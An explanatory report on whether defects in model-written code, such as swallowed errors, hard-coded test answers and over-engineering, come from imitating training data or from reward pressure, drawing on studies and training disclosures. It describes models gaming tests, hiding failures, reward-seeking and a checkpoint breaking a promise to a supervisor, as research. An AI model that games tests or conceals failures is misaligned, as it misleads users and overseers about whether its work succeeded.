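# Why the causes of defects in model-written code are hard to separate

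## What defects are at issue, and what might cause them?

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Programmers use them to write software, either by asking for a single function or by running a coding agent, a program that lets the model read a repository, edit files and run tests until it finishes a task. Much of this code works, but it also has recurring faults, and users of different companies' models complain about the same ones.

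Explanations for these faults are mostly guesswork. Models may repeat bad habits from the code they learned from, or companies may later train them in a way that rewards those habits. Developers should clean the training data if models copy the faults, but that may do little if the reward produces them, in which case developers need a different reward.

### Three recurring defects

A swallowed error is a failure that the code catches and hides, so that the program continues with a missing or invented value. This Python function should compute a server's average response time from a log file:

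```python
def average_response_time(path):
    try:
        times = [float(line) for line in open(path)]
        return sum(times) / len(times)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

An exception is Python's signal that an operation has failed. Unless some code catches it, the program stops and prints the reason. Here the last two lines catch every exception. If the file is missing, or empty, or has the word "timeout" on one line where a number should be, the function returns 0, and anyone reading the result concludes that the server is very fast. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a set of checks for this kind of fault, calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", which means that a program's outputs should accurately represent whether it succeeded. The defect is hiding the failure from whatever depends on the result. Catching an exception is not itself a defect, since a program has to catch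 one to retry a dropped connection.

A special-cased test is code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. Suppose the task is to return the nth prime number, and the tests ask for the first, fifth and tenth:

```python
def nth_prime(n):
    if n == 1:
        return 2
    if n == 5:
        return 11
    if n == 10:
        return 29
    return 2
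```

Code can pass all three of its tests and still give a wrong answer for nearly every other input. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper on suppressing unwanted traits during training, defines this defect as code that passes the specified tests but does not solve the problem in general. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, adds a case that fits two kinds of defect. The code wraps everything in a blanket exception handler and raises whichever type of exception the test expects, without detecting the condition that should trigger it. It passes the test but misreports every unrelated failure.

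Over-engineering means more layers, options, checks or fallbacks than the task needs. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes one line of arithmetic. An over-engineered version looks like this:

```python
class ConversionStrategy:
    def convert(self, value):
        raise NotImplementedError

class CelsiusToFahrenheit(ConversionStrategy):
    def convert(self, value):
        return value * 9 / 5 + 32

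class TemperatureConverter:
    def __init__(self, strategy=None):
        self.strategy = strategy or CelsiusToFahrenheit()

    def convert(self, value):
        try:
            return self.strategy.convert(value)
        except TypeError:
            return self.strategy.convert(float(value))
```

Model-written code can be correct but needlessly hard for the next person to read or change. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) identifies this defect by comparing a model's change with the human reference solution and counting the classes, configuration options, general-purpose machinery and wrappers that appear only in the model's change.

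How common these defects are depends on what one counts. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 agent patches that had solved their tasks and classed 2,717 of the 15,191 code units in them, about 18%, as unneeded. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on tasks where a stated fact made some precaution pointless. The models took the precaution anyway in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. That count includes more than bad code, such as redundant test runs and requests to reconfirm a decision. The rate for the category closest to the defects discussed here, protection against failures that cannot happen, ranged from 12.7% to 48.7%.

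Ordinary quality checks catch little of this. Of the runs with a needless precaution, 92.7% still passed the task's tests. A standard code analyser doesn't help much with swallowed errors either. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran one with about 550 rules over Java code from five models, and exception handling made up less than 0.1% of the flagged code smells (patterns in working code that make it harder to read or maintain). Those older models may rarely have swallowed errors on those exercises, or the rules may rarely have caught it.

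The damage tends to appear later, when new work builds on the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted the same follow-on task on top of either human or agent code. Success was usually lower on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Differences in input validation and error handling were among the clearest predictors of when agents succeeded only on the human code, while traditional complexity measures mostly did not explain the gap.

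At least one developer, Anthropic, acknowledges two of the defects in its own products. *Prompting best practices*, its guide for programmers, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to "overengineer" and that Claude can focus too heavily on making tests pass. It supplies wording to paste into prompts, including an instruction not to add error handling or fallbacks "for scenarios that can't happen". The guide does not give a cause for either defect.

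### The stages of training

Developers build a coding model in stages, and each stage has its own source of lessons.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, which consists of text and code. At each position in that data, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that comes next more probable. Nobody runs the code or checks that it works, so the model is trained to predict both code that silently ignores an exception and code that handles one carefully.

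Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mix of data, which often includes instruction-style examples and text that other models wrote. These two stages produce the base model, which can continue a half-written file but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example prompts and answers. The model is still learning by imitation, but from a chosen set of examples. Another model often wrote the answers, so the model being trained also picks up that model's habits.

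In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. The score can come from human raters, a second model, or automatic tests. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) excerpted, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of 2025. This kind of training needs no example of a good program, but it cannot directly correct defects that the score doesn't measure.

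### Imitation and pressure

On the imitation account, a model writes defective code because defective code was common in its training data. Parris scanned 955 files from human programmers and 955 files of similar size, in the same languages, from AI agents. The scan flagged 185 exception-handling failures in the human files and 263 in the agents' files. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found, with older models, that the kinds of code smell rank in much the same order in human and model code. This similarity fits imitation, but copying alone does not obviously explain why the agents' files have 1.4 times as many exception-handling failures. Models may copy some code, such as tutorials, more than the average repository, which could explain the difference, but these counts cannot test that.

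The pressure account puts the cause in post-training. Tests, raters or model judges reward code that does not visibly fail, and hiding a failure is one way not to fail visibly. A made-up example shows how this could work with tests alone:

1. The task is to print a daily sales report with four lines: the date, the number of orders, the total in dollars and the total in euros. Four tests check one line each, and the reward is the fraction of tests passed.
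2. The model writes several attempts. In some of them the exchange-rate lookup has a bug, say a misspelled field name, and raises an exception.
3. Without a handler, the exception stops the program before it prints anything. All four tests fail and the reward is 0.
4. With a handler that catches the exception and sets the rate to 0, the program prints the report. The euro line is wrong, the other three lines are right, and the reward is 0.75.
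5. Training compares the attempts and makes the tokens of the better-scoring ones more probable, the handler's tokens included.

Both programs contain the same bug, and the entire difference in reward comes from hiding it. Let *p* be the probability that the lookup works, and let *s* be the share of tests that pass when the lookup fails but the program hides the failure. The average reward is *p* without the handler and *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* with it. The gain from adding the handler is therefore (1 − *p*)*s*, which is never negative and is largest on tasks where the model often makes mistakes.

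The argument depends heavily on how the tests work. If every test depends on the missing value, *s* is zero and the handler gains nothing. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the handler helps only when no test checks the euro line. A test that requires the program to raise an error when the rate is missing would penalize the handler. Some real training does give partial credit, though. *X-Coder* (2026), a competitive programming project, used the fraction of tests passed as its reward and scored eight attempts at each problem on the same tests.

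Results from the same project make it harder to explain why models special-case tests. Stored answers raise a model's score only if it can see or has memorised the inputs that are scored. The researchers read 700 of their model's outputs after reinforcement learning and found 56 that hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and four more that guessed. Of those 60 outputs, 59 failed every hidden test, so the habit gained the model little or nothing on that benchmark. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded the habit, or the model may have picked it up at an earlier stage of training, and reading the finished model's outputs cannot distinguish the two.

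An unneeded class doesn't affect whether tests pass, so pressure towards over-engineering would more plausibly come from raters or judges who mistake longer code for more thorough code. Parris also gives raters the central role in explaining swallowed errors. His "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" is that people reviewing code penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong or degraded result, and that training on their ratings therefore teaches models to suppress visible failure.

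The best-known statement of the pressure account is a social media post of 9 October 2025, in which Karpathy (2025) wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", blamed reinforcement learning, and asked for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". One reply described models that inject fake values so that a function can never fail. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, reports the pattern in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. An agent asked to group wiki pages by topic with a particular clustering algorithm will tend to add a simpler fallback, such as alphabetical grouping, in case the algorithm fails. The user may then not know which method produced the result. Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often during reinforcement learning. Other programmers have made the same argument online, pointing to related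 habits such as adding default values for data that should always exist.

None of these writers ran an experiment on training. They observed how finished products behave and inferred a process that would produce that behaviour. Karpathy's post opens with "I don't know what labs are doing". Goedecke allows that the companies may have asked for fallbacks in a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that users do not see), in which case neither explanation would be needed for that behaviour. Parris has counts, but they compare agents with people, and a gap between the two could come from any stage. He lists a comparison of base models with models trained on human feedback as future work.

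The advocates can also explain different defects by different causes. Karpathy, the person most associated with blaming the reward, has attributed a different fault to imitation. In a podcast interview the same month, which Willison (2025) quotes, he complained that models kept misunderstanding his unusual code because they had "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things on the Internet.

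### What it means to call something a cause

In this report, training data or a training stage causes a defect if changing it would have changed the defect rate. Let D(*P*, *Q*) be the defect rate of a model with next-token training data *P* and post-training *Q*. Imitation is a cause if D(*P*, *Q*) is higher than D(*P′*, *Q*), where *P′* is the same data with, for example, the swallowed errors repaired. Pressure is a cause if D(*P*, *Q*) is higher than D(*P*, *Q′*), where *Q′* is the same post-training with a reward that penalises hidden failures. Both can be causes in the same model. Whether either one counts as a cause depends on the replacement chosen, since deleting all exception handlers from the data is a different change from repairing the bad ones.

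Luo and colleagues ran a comparison of this form, but varied prompts and repositories instead of training. They built 200 pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as whether the data that a precaution would protect can be regenerated. Agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and still took it in 24.2% of runs with it. Because the rest of the task stayed the same, the fact caused the difference, but the comparison does not show what caused the remaining 24.2%. Showing that something in training caused it would require two models that differ only in *P* or only in *Q*, and anyone who uses a finished commercial model has just one number, D(*P*, *Q*).

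The missing comparisons are hard to make for three reasons. The companies with the strongest models do not release their base models or training data, so outsiders cannot vary a training stage or examine the model as it was before that stage. The stages also overlap, because mid-training data can contain instruction-style answers, and the answers used in fine-tuning can come from models that have already been through reinforcement learning. Finally, programmers publish model-written code and later models train on it, so a habit that a reward created in one generation of models can look like simple imitation in the next.

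## What is hidden about frontier code models?

To trace a defect to its source, an outsider would need the base model's weights, the mix of next-token training data, the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning tasks with their graders (the tests or models that score each attempt), intermediate checkpoints, and the system prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish almost none of this for their leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The system prompt is a partial exception. Anthropic, for example, began posting the prompts for its Claude chat apps in 2024.

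These models are closed, which means they run on servers the developer or its partners control, and customers see only the output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data secret. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

| Item | What an outsider cannot check without it | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
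|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Whether the defect existed before post-training | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Data mixes | How common the defect was in the text and code that the model imitated | In outline | Seldom in full | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples | Whether the model copied the defect from example answers | No | Seldom | Yes |
| RL tasks and graders | Whether the defect raised the reward | No | Seldom | Yes |
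| Intermediate checkpoints | When in training the defect appeared or grew | No | Seldom | Yes |
| System prompt | Whether the company asked for the behaviour | Sometimes | User writes it | User writes it |

The missing graders make the pressure account the hardest to test. In the sales-report example, the gain from the handler was (1 − *p*)*s*. Outsiders can estimate *p*, the chance that the code works, by running the model on similar tasks. But *s*, the share of tests passed despite a hidden failure, depends on the company's tests, so outsiders can't tell whether hiding a failure was rewarded without seeing those tests.

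Researchers could not fully separate the causes of a defect with the base weights alone. If a base model wrote code that silently ignores errors as often as the finished product does, post-training would not be needed to explain the defect. The base model could still have learned it from either human repositories or model-written answers in the mid-training mix, and researchers would need the training data to tell which.

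The system prompt is the easiest hidden factor to work around. Programmers who call a model through the developer's API normally write the system prompt themselves, and can leave out anything about fallbacks. If the model still writes fallbacks, the product's prompt did not cause them, assuming the company adds no hidden text.

### What open-weight releases include

Developers who release a model's weights rarely release its training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues needed models with public training data for *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which tests whether models repeat bugs from that data. In October 2025 they checked the 50 best models on the EvalPlus leaderboard, which ranks models on short programming problems. Only two had open training data, and both were instruction-tuned versions of StarCoder2, a family whose largest model has 15 billion weights.

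That count is more than a year old and covers one narrow benchmark, so it does not represent all of today's coding agents. Fully open models have kept appearing, including Olmo 3 from the nonprofit Ai2. But the strongest open-weight models are far larger than StarCoder2. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights, 200 times as many, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to take first place among open-weight models.

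Partial disclosure also limits what researchers can infer about a model's training data. The developers of Mellum-4B, another model that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used, trained it on a public code collection and on private datasets. Finding a piece of bad code in the public collection is evidence that the model was trained on it, but code that is missing from that collection could still be in the private datasets.

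Whether a developer releases a base checkpoint is a separate matter, and practice varies even within a family:

- DeepSeek offers a base checkpoint of V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, among the downloads for its V4 family.
- Alibaba's Qwen3.5 comes in sizes from 0.8 billion to 397 billion weights, and only some of them have base models, as Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, noted. Qwen released a "pre-trained only" version of the 9-billion model, while Qwen labels the repository for the largest one as post-trained.
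- Moonshot AI included a base checkpoint when it released Kimi-K2 (2025). It has since released the weights and technical report of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), but news that a company has released "the weights" does not tell a researcher which stage of training they come from. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3.

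Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, suspects that companies are releasing base models less often. The start-up Arcee AI compared the base model of its Trinity Large with that of the older GLM-4.5. Raschka assumed that Arcee had not used newer base models because "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days".

A released base model may not be free of chat training either. On the card for its 9-billion-parameter base model, Qwen says it trained the control tokens, which mark the start and end of a chat turn, so that users could fine-tune the model more efficiently. The training data therefore evidently included some chat-formatted text. If the model writes code that silently ignores errors, a researcher cannot assume that it learned to do so only from ordinary repositories.

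### gpt-oss and the attempt to recover its base

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, without their base versions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the pretraining data in one short paragraph. OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered the data for harmful content. For post-training, it used reinforcement learning similar to what it used for o3, on problems from coding, mathematics, science "and more".

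None of this shows how often code in the training data hid failures, or whether the graders gave partial credit. People who download gpt-oss can still measure only D(*P*, *Q*), the finished model's defect rate.

Less than two weeks later Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to get the missing base model back. As VentureBeat (2025) explains, he reasoned that post-training leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining in place, so a small correction might restore the base model's behaviour. He did it in three steps:

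1. He attached a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to three of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers. This came to about 60 million weights, or 0.3% of the model's total, and he left the rest alone.
2. He trained the adapter to predict the next token in about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The aim was to bring back free text generation without teaching the model anything new.
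3. After four days of training on eight GPUs, he merged the adapter into the model and released the result as gpt-oss-20b-base.

The new model continues ordinary text, no longer reasons step by step by default, and produces text the original refuses to write. Some effects of the post-training remain. When a prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes acts like a polite chatbot again, and with the original chat format it can still do reasoning tasks.

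Morris says he "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. He does not claim to have recovered the original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because that requires the original model.

The error could also be large for coding behavior, which is what matters here. Morris trained the model to predict web text, and two models can do that equally well while handling exceptions in code quite differently. Nearly all of the weights still retain whatever changes post-training made.

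Testing whether gpt-oss-20b-base swallows errors can't settle whether the original base model did. If gpt-oss-20b-base swallows errors, the original may have done so too, or the behavior may be left over from reinforcement learning, like the polite chatbot. If it doesn't, the original may not have either, or training on the 20,000 documents may have weakened a behavior the original had.

A better test of the method would compare its reconstruction with a real base model, using a post-trained model whose base is public. Morris planned to try Qwen's instruction-following models next, which would allow this comparison because Qwen publishes some of its base models. A close match in exception handling would make gpt-oss-20b-base more credible evidence about this defect.

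### Composer 2, a model with two developers

Outsiders sometimes do not know which company trained the base model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. Within a day, a developer inspecting the traffic found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to the investment firm Heavybit in *The Base Layer Will Be Open* (2026).

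Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that, according to a Cursor vice-president, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) outlines what Cursor added. Cursor continued next-token training on data that was mostly code, extended the model to longer inputs, and fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product. The reward covered correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with additional rewards for coding style.

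During reinforcement learning, Cursor's model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor was monitoring for such behaviour and added rewards when it saw a need. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to clutter its code, although Cursor doesn't say how often this happened. Someone with access only to the finished model would not see that the habit had appeared and been corrected.

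A swallowed error in code written by Composer 2 could come from Moonshot's data, Moonshot's post-training, Cursor's extra code, Cursor's fine-tuning examples or Cursor's rewards. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", meaning the model it started from, but does not specify whether Moonshot had already post-trained that checkpoint. If Moonshot had, Cursor's large round of next-token training came after Moonshot's reinforcement learning, and "before post-training" could refer to more than one point in the model's history.

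Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2 would at best show the combined effect of everything Cursor did. Cursor built Composer 2.5 the same way, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that model's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Later Cursor models may not have a public base model to compare with. In June 2026, Cursor announced a model of more than 1.5 trillion weights that it had pretrained itself, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026).

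Cursor ran one experiment with nearly the right design, varying *P* while holding *Q* fixed. It gave a smaller Qwen coding model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned each version on a small dataset and put it through an identical reinforcement learning run. The versions that were better at predicting code earned more reward. Cursor measured only reward, but counting swallowed errors in the same three models would have shown whether the extra pretraining changed how often those errors occurred.

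### What a developer can measure from inside

OpenAI has used its access to intermediate checkpoints to study a similar question. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research examined several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, before any safety training, to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this dependence reward-seeking.

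Asking the model would be unreliable, and a model may distrust claims in its prompt. The researchers therefore changed its beliefs with synthetic-document fine-tuning, which is continued next-token training on invented documents:

1. They wrote articles and textbook passages describing graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
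2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each wrote comprehensions.

The "grader gap" is the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants comprehensions, minus the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants loops. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership's preference instead would have a negative gap, because that preference is also reversed between the copies. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero.

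Across three neutral features of coding style, the gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the researchers set authorities other than the grader against each other, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

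All of these checkpoints share the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining data cannot explain the rise. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to graders. It is weaker evidence about defects, because the researchers measured harmless style choices and honesty, not swallowed errors or special-cased tests. A single run also does not show which tasks or graders were responsible.

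Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit its tests out of narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. Swallowing errors could be another such habit. If so, the model might swallow errors more often as training continues, even if the grader gap did not grow.

Only OpenAI could apply the method to the checkpoints of o3, but researchers elsewhere can apply it to open-weight models. Højmark and colleagues tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap on comprehensions was 86 points for that version and 33 for the unmodified model.

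Anthropic has studied its own production reinforcement learning and also publishes findings from inside the company. Højmark and colleagues cite its safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Readers of such reports get the percentage but not the episodes, so they cannot count defects that the company did not look for.

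### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have serious safety reasons to keep weights private. As OpenAI explained when it released gpt-oss, attackers can fine-tune downloaded weights to remove refusals, and the developer can no longer add safeguards or withdraw access. Base models are a greater concern because they have no trained refusals. Morris's reconstructed base model, for example, would give instructions for building a weapon.

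How much danger a release adds depends on the model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful biological and cyber tasks and concluded that the fine-tuned model still fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already came close to matching it.

That reassurance does not extend to much stronger models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, its cybersecurity skills revived the argument that defenders would not be ready for an open-weight equivalent. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, objected that this argument bases one broad policy on many unknowns, and that the policy could itself weaken cybersecurity.

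Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models and training details private. Training is expensive, and Heavybit notes that giving a model away earns no API revenue. Rivals could also copy what a company publishes. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that for coding agents, the most important things to copy are now the reinforcement learning environments and the prompts that place agents in them, and that these are much easier to hide than a model's answers. Outsiders would need the same environments and prompts to test the pressure account. Base models may also carry legal risk, since Morris's version reproduced three of the six book excerpts he tried.

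The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights. It is much weaker for the grader of an ordinary coding task or a count of swallowed errors in the training data, so withholding those has to be justified mainly on commercial grounds. Neither safety nor commercial interest gives a company much reason to withhold defect rates measured at successive checkpoints, which would reveal no weights, training examples or graders. OpenAI has already published its reward-seeking results by checkpoint.

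## What does matching model code to training data show?

When a model's training data is public, researchers can check whether its mistakes also appear in that data. They can use this to test the imitation account without access to any company's graders. But model code and human code can share faults for reasons other than copying.

### Looking up bugs and their fixes

Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind. They took 16,899 pairs of Java statements from open-source projects. Each pair consists of a buggy line, such as a loop that runs once too often because it uses `<=` instead of `<`, and the line a programmer later replaced it with. For each pair, they checked whether either version was in the training data and which version a model was more likely to write.

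They searched the Stack v2, a public collection of 68 terabytes of code, and found neither version for two-thirds of the pairs. They then tested models trained on at least part of the collection: StarCoder2 in three sizes, Mellum-4B, and SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face.

| Found in the Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average commits until the fix | Fix has the higher geometric mean | Fix has the higher minimum |
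|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 | 57% | 76% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 | 44% | 78% |

The last two columns are results for StarCoder2-7B. The researchers gave the model the code that comes before the statement and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the bug and each token of the fix. They summarised each list of probabilities in several ways, including the minimum and the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* probabilities.

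By geometric mean, the fix scored higher than the bug in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the corpus, but in 44% when only the bug was, as we would expect if the model imitates its training data. By ordinary average, the share fell further, from 60% to 38%. By minimum, the fix scored higher in at least two-thirds of pairs in every group, and most often where the model had seen only the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take this as a sign that the minimum captures something about correctness beyond familiarity.

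Exposure mattered more for some types of bug than for others. All the models whose results were broken down by bug type favoured the right operator, whichever version was in the corpus. When the bug was a wrong number, they tended to favour the version in the corpus. This makes sense if the surrounding code usually shows which operator belongs in a line but often doesn't show whether a timeout should be 30 or 60.

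The researchers also had each model write five continuations of the preceding lines of code, then checked whether any reproduced the bug or the fix exactly. Every model reproduced bugs more often than fixes in all four exposure groups. Bugs were most common where only the bug was in the corpus and least common where neither version was. Having only the fix in the corpus made StarCoder2 modestly more likely to write it, but made little or no difference to SmolLM3. The three sizes of StarCoder2 produced similar results.

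The SmolLM3 version tested had no instruction tuning, so this kind of mistake can occur without post-training. However, a wrong operator or number in one line is quite different from a swallowed error, and reinforcement learning on tests would normally discourage such one-line mistakes.

### Why models wrote the bug even when only the fix was in the corpus

Much of this result follows from how researchers collect such pairs. A pair exists only where a programmer first wrote the wrong line and someone later corrected it. The buggy line is what a person wrote after the preceding code, so a model that predicts human code well will tend to predict it too, even if that exact bug was never in its training data. Because the dataset leaves out lines that programmers got right the first time, the result does not show that models write more wrong lines than right ones in general.

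The person who fixed the line may also have had information that the models lacked. A failing test, a bug report or a definition in another file can show that a line is wrong. The models' input was only the earlier part of the same file, up to 2,048 tokens, and that text may fit the faulty and the corrected line equally well.

Similar mistakes elsewhere in the corpus could also outweigh one copy of the fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus, cited by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, found that about 17% of the files in the Stack v2 have a newer version, and that about 17% of those newer versions fix a bug. Roughly 3% of the files therefore contain a bug that somebody has since fixed.

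Having only the fix in the corpus helped much less than having only the bug hurt, though the two effects should have been about equal if the models were mainly reciting memorised lines. One possible reason is that the groups differ in more than exposure. Bugs in the only-the-bug group lasted an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) before anyone fixed them, more than twice the average for the whole dataset. These bugs may look more natural than the rest. Programmers would then overlook them for longer, giving them more time to enter the corpus, and they would also be easier for models to predict. The higher rate of bugs in this group is some evidence for imitation, but the study cannot show how much of the difference is due to exposure.

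### Why probability scores and generated code disagree

Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe the gap between the minimum and the generated code as a difference between what a model "knows" and what sampling produces. A simpler explanation is that the minimum does not measure how likely a model is to write a statement. A model writes one token at a time, so the chance that it produces a whole statement is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the fix has three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, and the bug has three with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1:

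| Measure | Fix | Bug | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.1 | Fix |
| Ordinary average | 0.4 | 0.63 | Bug |
| Chance of writing the whole statement | 0.064 | 0.081 | Bug |

The minimum favours the fix, but the model writes the bug more often. Nothing has gone wrong in the sampling.

The geometric mean is closer to the model's chance of writing the statement, but it removes the effect of length. A fix of eight tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a higher geometric mean than a bug of five tokens with a probability of 0.75 each, yet the model is more likely to write the bug (0.24 against 0.17) because the bug is shorter. Fixes tend to be longer in this dataset, often because the programmer added a missing check or argument.

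The scores also count every pair equally, while generated code mostly reflects the pairs in which the model is likely to write one of the two versions. Suppose the fix has a probability of 0.002 and the bug 0.001 in 60 pairs, while the bug has a probability of 0.3 and the fix 0.1 in another 40. The fix scores higher in 60% of the pairs, but generated code will match the bug nearly three times as often as the fix. Generated code is therefore the better guide to what a programmer would receive, and probability scores are more useful for studying cases in which the model rarely writes either version.

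### What a search of the training data can miss

Even with a public corpus, it is surprisingly hard to establish that a model has or hasn't seen a piece of code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Data Portraits, a tool that stores compact fingerprints of the corpus in 90 gigabytes. It works as follows:

1. The tool's developers took a 50-character piece of each file at every 50th character, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stored a fingerprint of each piece.
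2. A query needs at least 99 characters to be certain of containing one complete piece. Most one-line bugs are shorter, so the researchers added surrounding code on both sides.
3. The tool compares every 50-character stretch of the query with the stored fingerprints. For a query of this length, one match is enough to count the line as seen.

The matching piece may not include the few characters that distinguish the bug from the fix. If it contains only code that the two versions share, the search counts both versions as seen, even if the corpus has only one. Some pairs in the "both versions" group may therefore belong in a single-version group.

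Different code can also have the same fingerprint, with a false-match rate of 0.1%. If that rate applies to each comparison, a 99-character query, which requires 50 comparisons, has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false match. This would matter most for the only-the-bug group, which makes up just 7% of the pairs.

The search can also miss relevant exposure because it finds only exact text. If a model had seen the same mistake many times with different variable names, the pair would still count as "neither". The search may also miss exposure from Mellum-4B's private data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues argue that this data made little difference, because Mellum's scores were nearly identical to StarCoder2-7B's. But in the "both" and "neither" groups, the two models' published figures match to two decimal places on six of the seven measures, which looks more like a mistake in the table than a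 finding.

Researchers without access to the training data can try to use the probabilities a model assigns to a piece of code to infer whether it was trained on that code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues judged the current methods too unreliable for their study. These methods would be the main option for a closed model, but many closed models don't show users full token probabilities.

This design would not work for swallowed errors even with better searching, because it needs an unexposed group for comparison. A corpus may lack a bug with a particular variable name and number, but a two-line handler that catches every exception and does nothing appears throughout public code, so every model has trained on it. Looking up individual lines cannot show whether models imitate such handlers, because that requires measuring how the defect rate changes when the handlers are more or less common in the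 training data.

### Smells that people and models share

Other researchers compare overall patterns instead of individual lines. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code*, by Paul, Zhu and Bayley, used 1,000 small Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The human baseline was the textbook's solution or a highly rated Stack Overflow answer. The models were GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex and Falcon-7B, all from 2021 to 2023. Three automatic checkers counted code smells in every solution.

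Across nine kinds of implementation smell, such as unexplained numbers and poor formatting, the correlation between human and model code ranged from 0.996 to 0.999, depending on the model. Across 25 programming topics, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. The researchers therefore suggest that smells in model code are "caused by smells in the training data".

The argument has a missing step, because the researchers did not measure any model's training data. They measured human answers to the same 1,000 tasks and let those stand in for it. A correlation between two sets of answers to the same tasks could have other causes:

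- **The tasks.** Harder tasks need longer programs, and longer programs have more places for a smell. The researchers counted smells per solution, without adjusting for length, and the counts rose with complexity for people and models alike.
- **The language.** Java requires even a tiny program to sit inside a class. One rule objects to classes that contain only static methods, which is how many people write a short exercise. It fired 912 times on the 1,000 human solutions and an average of 918 times on the models'.
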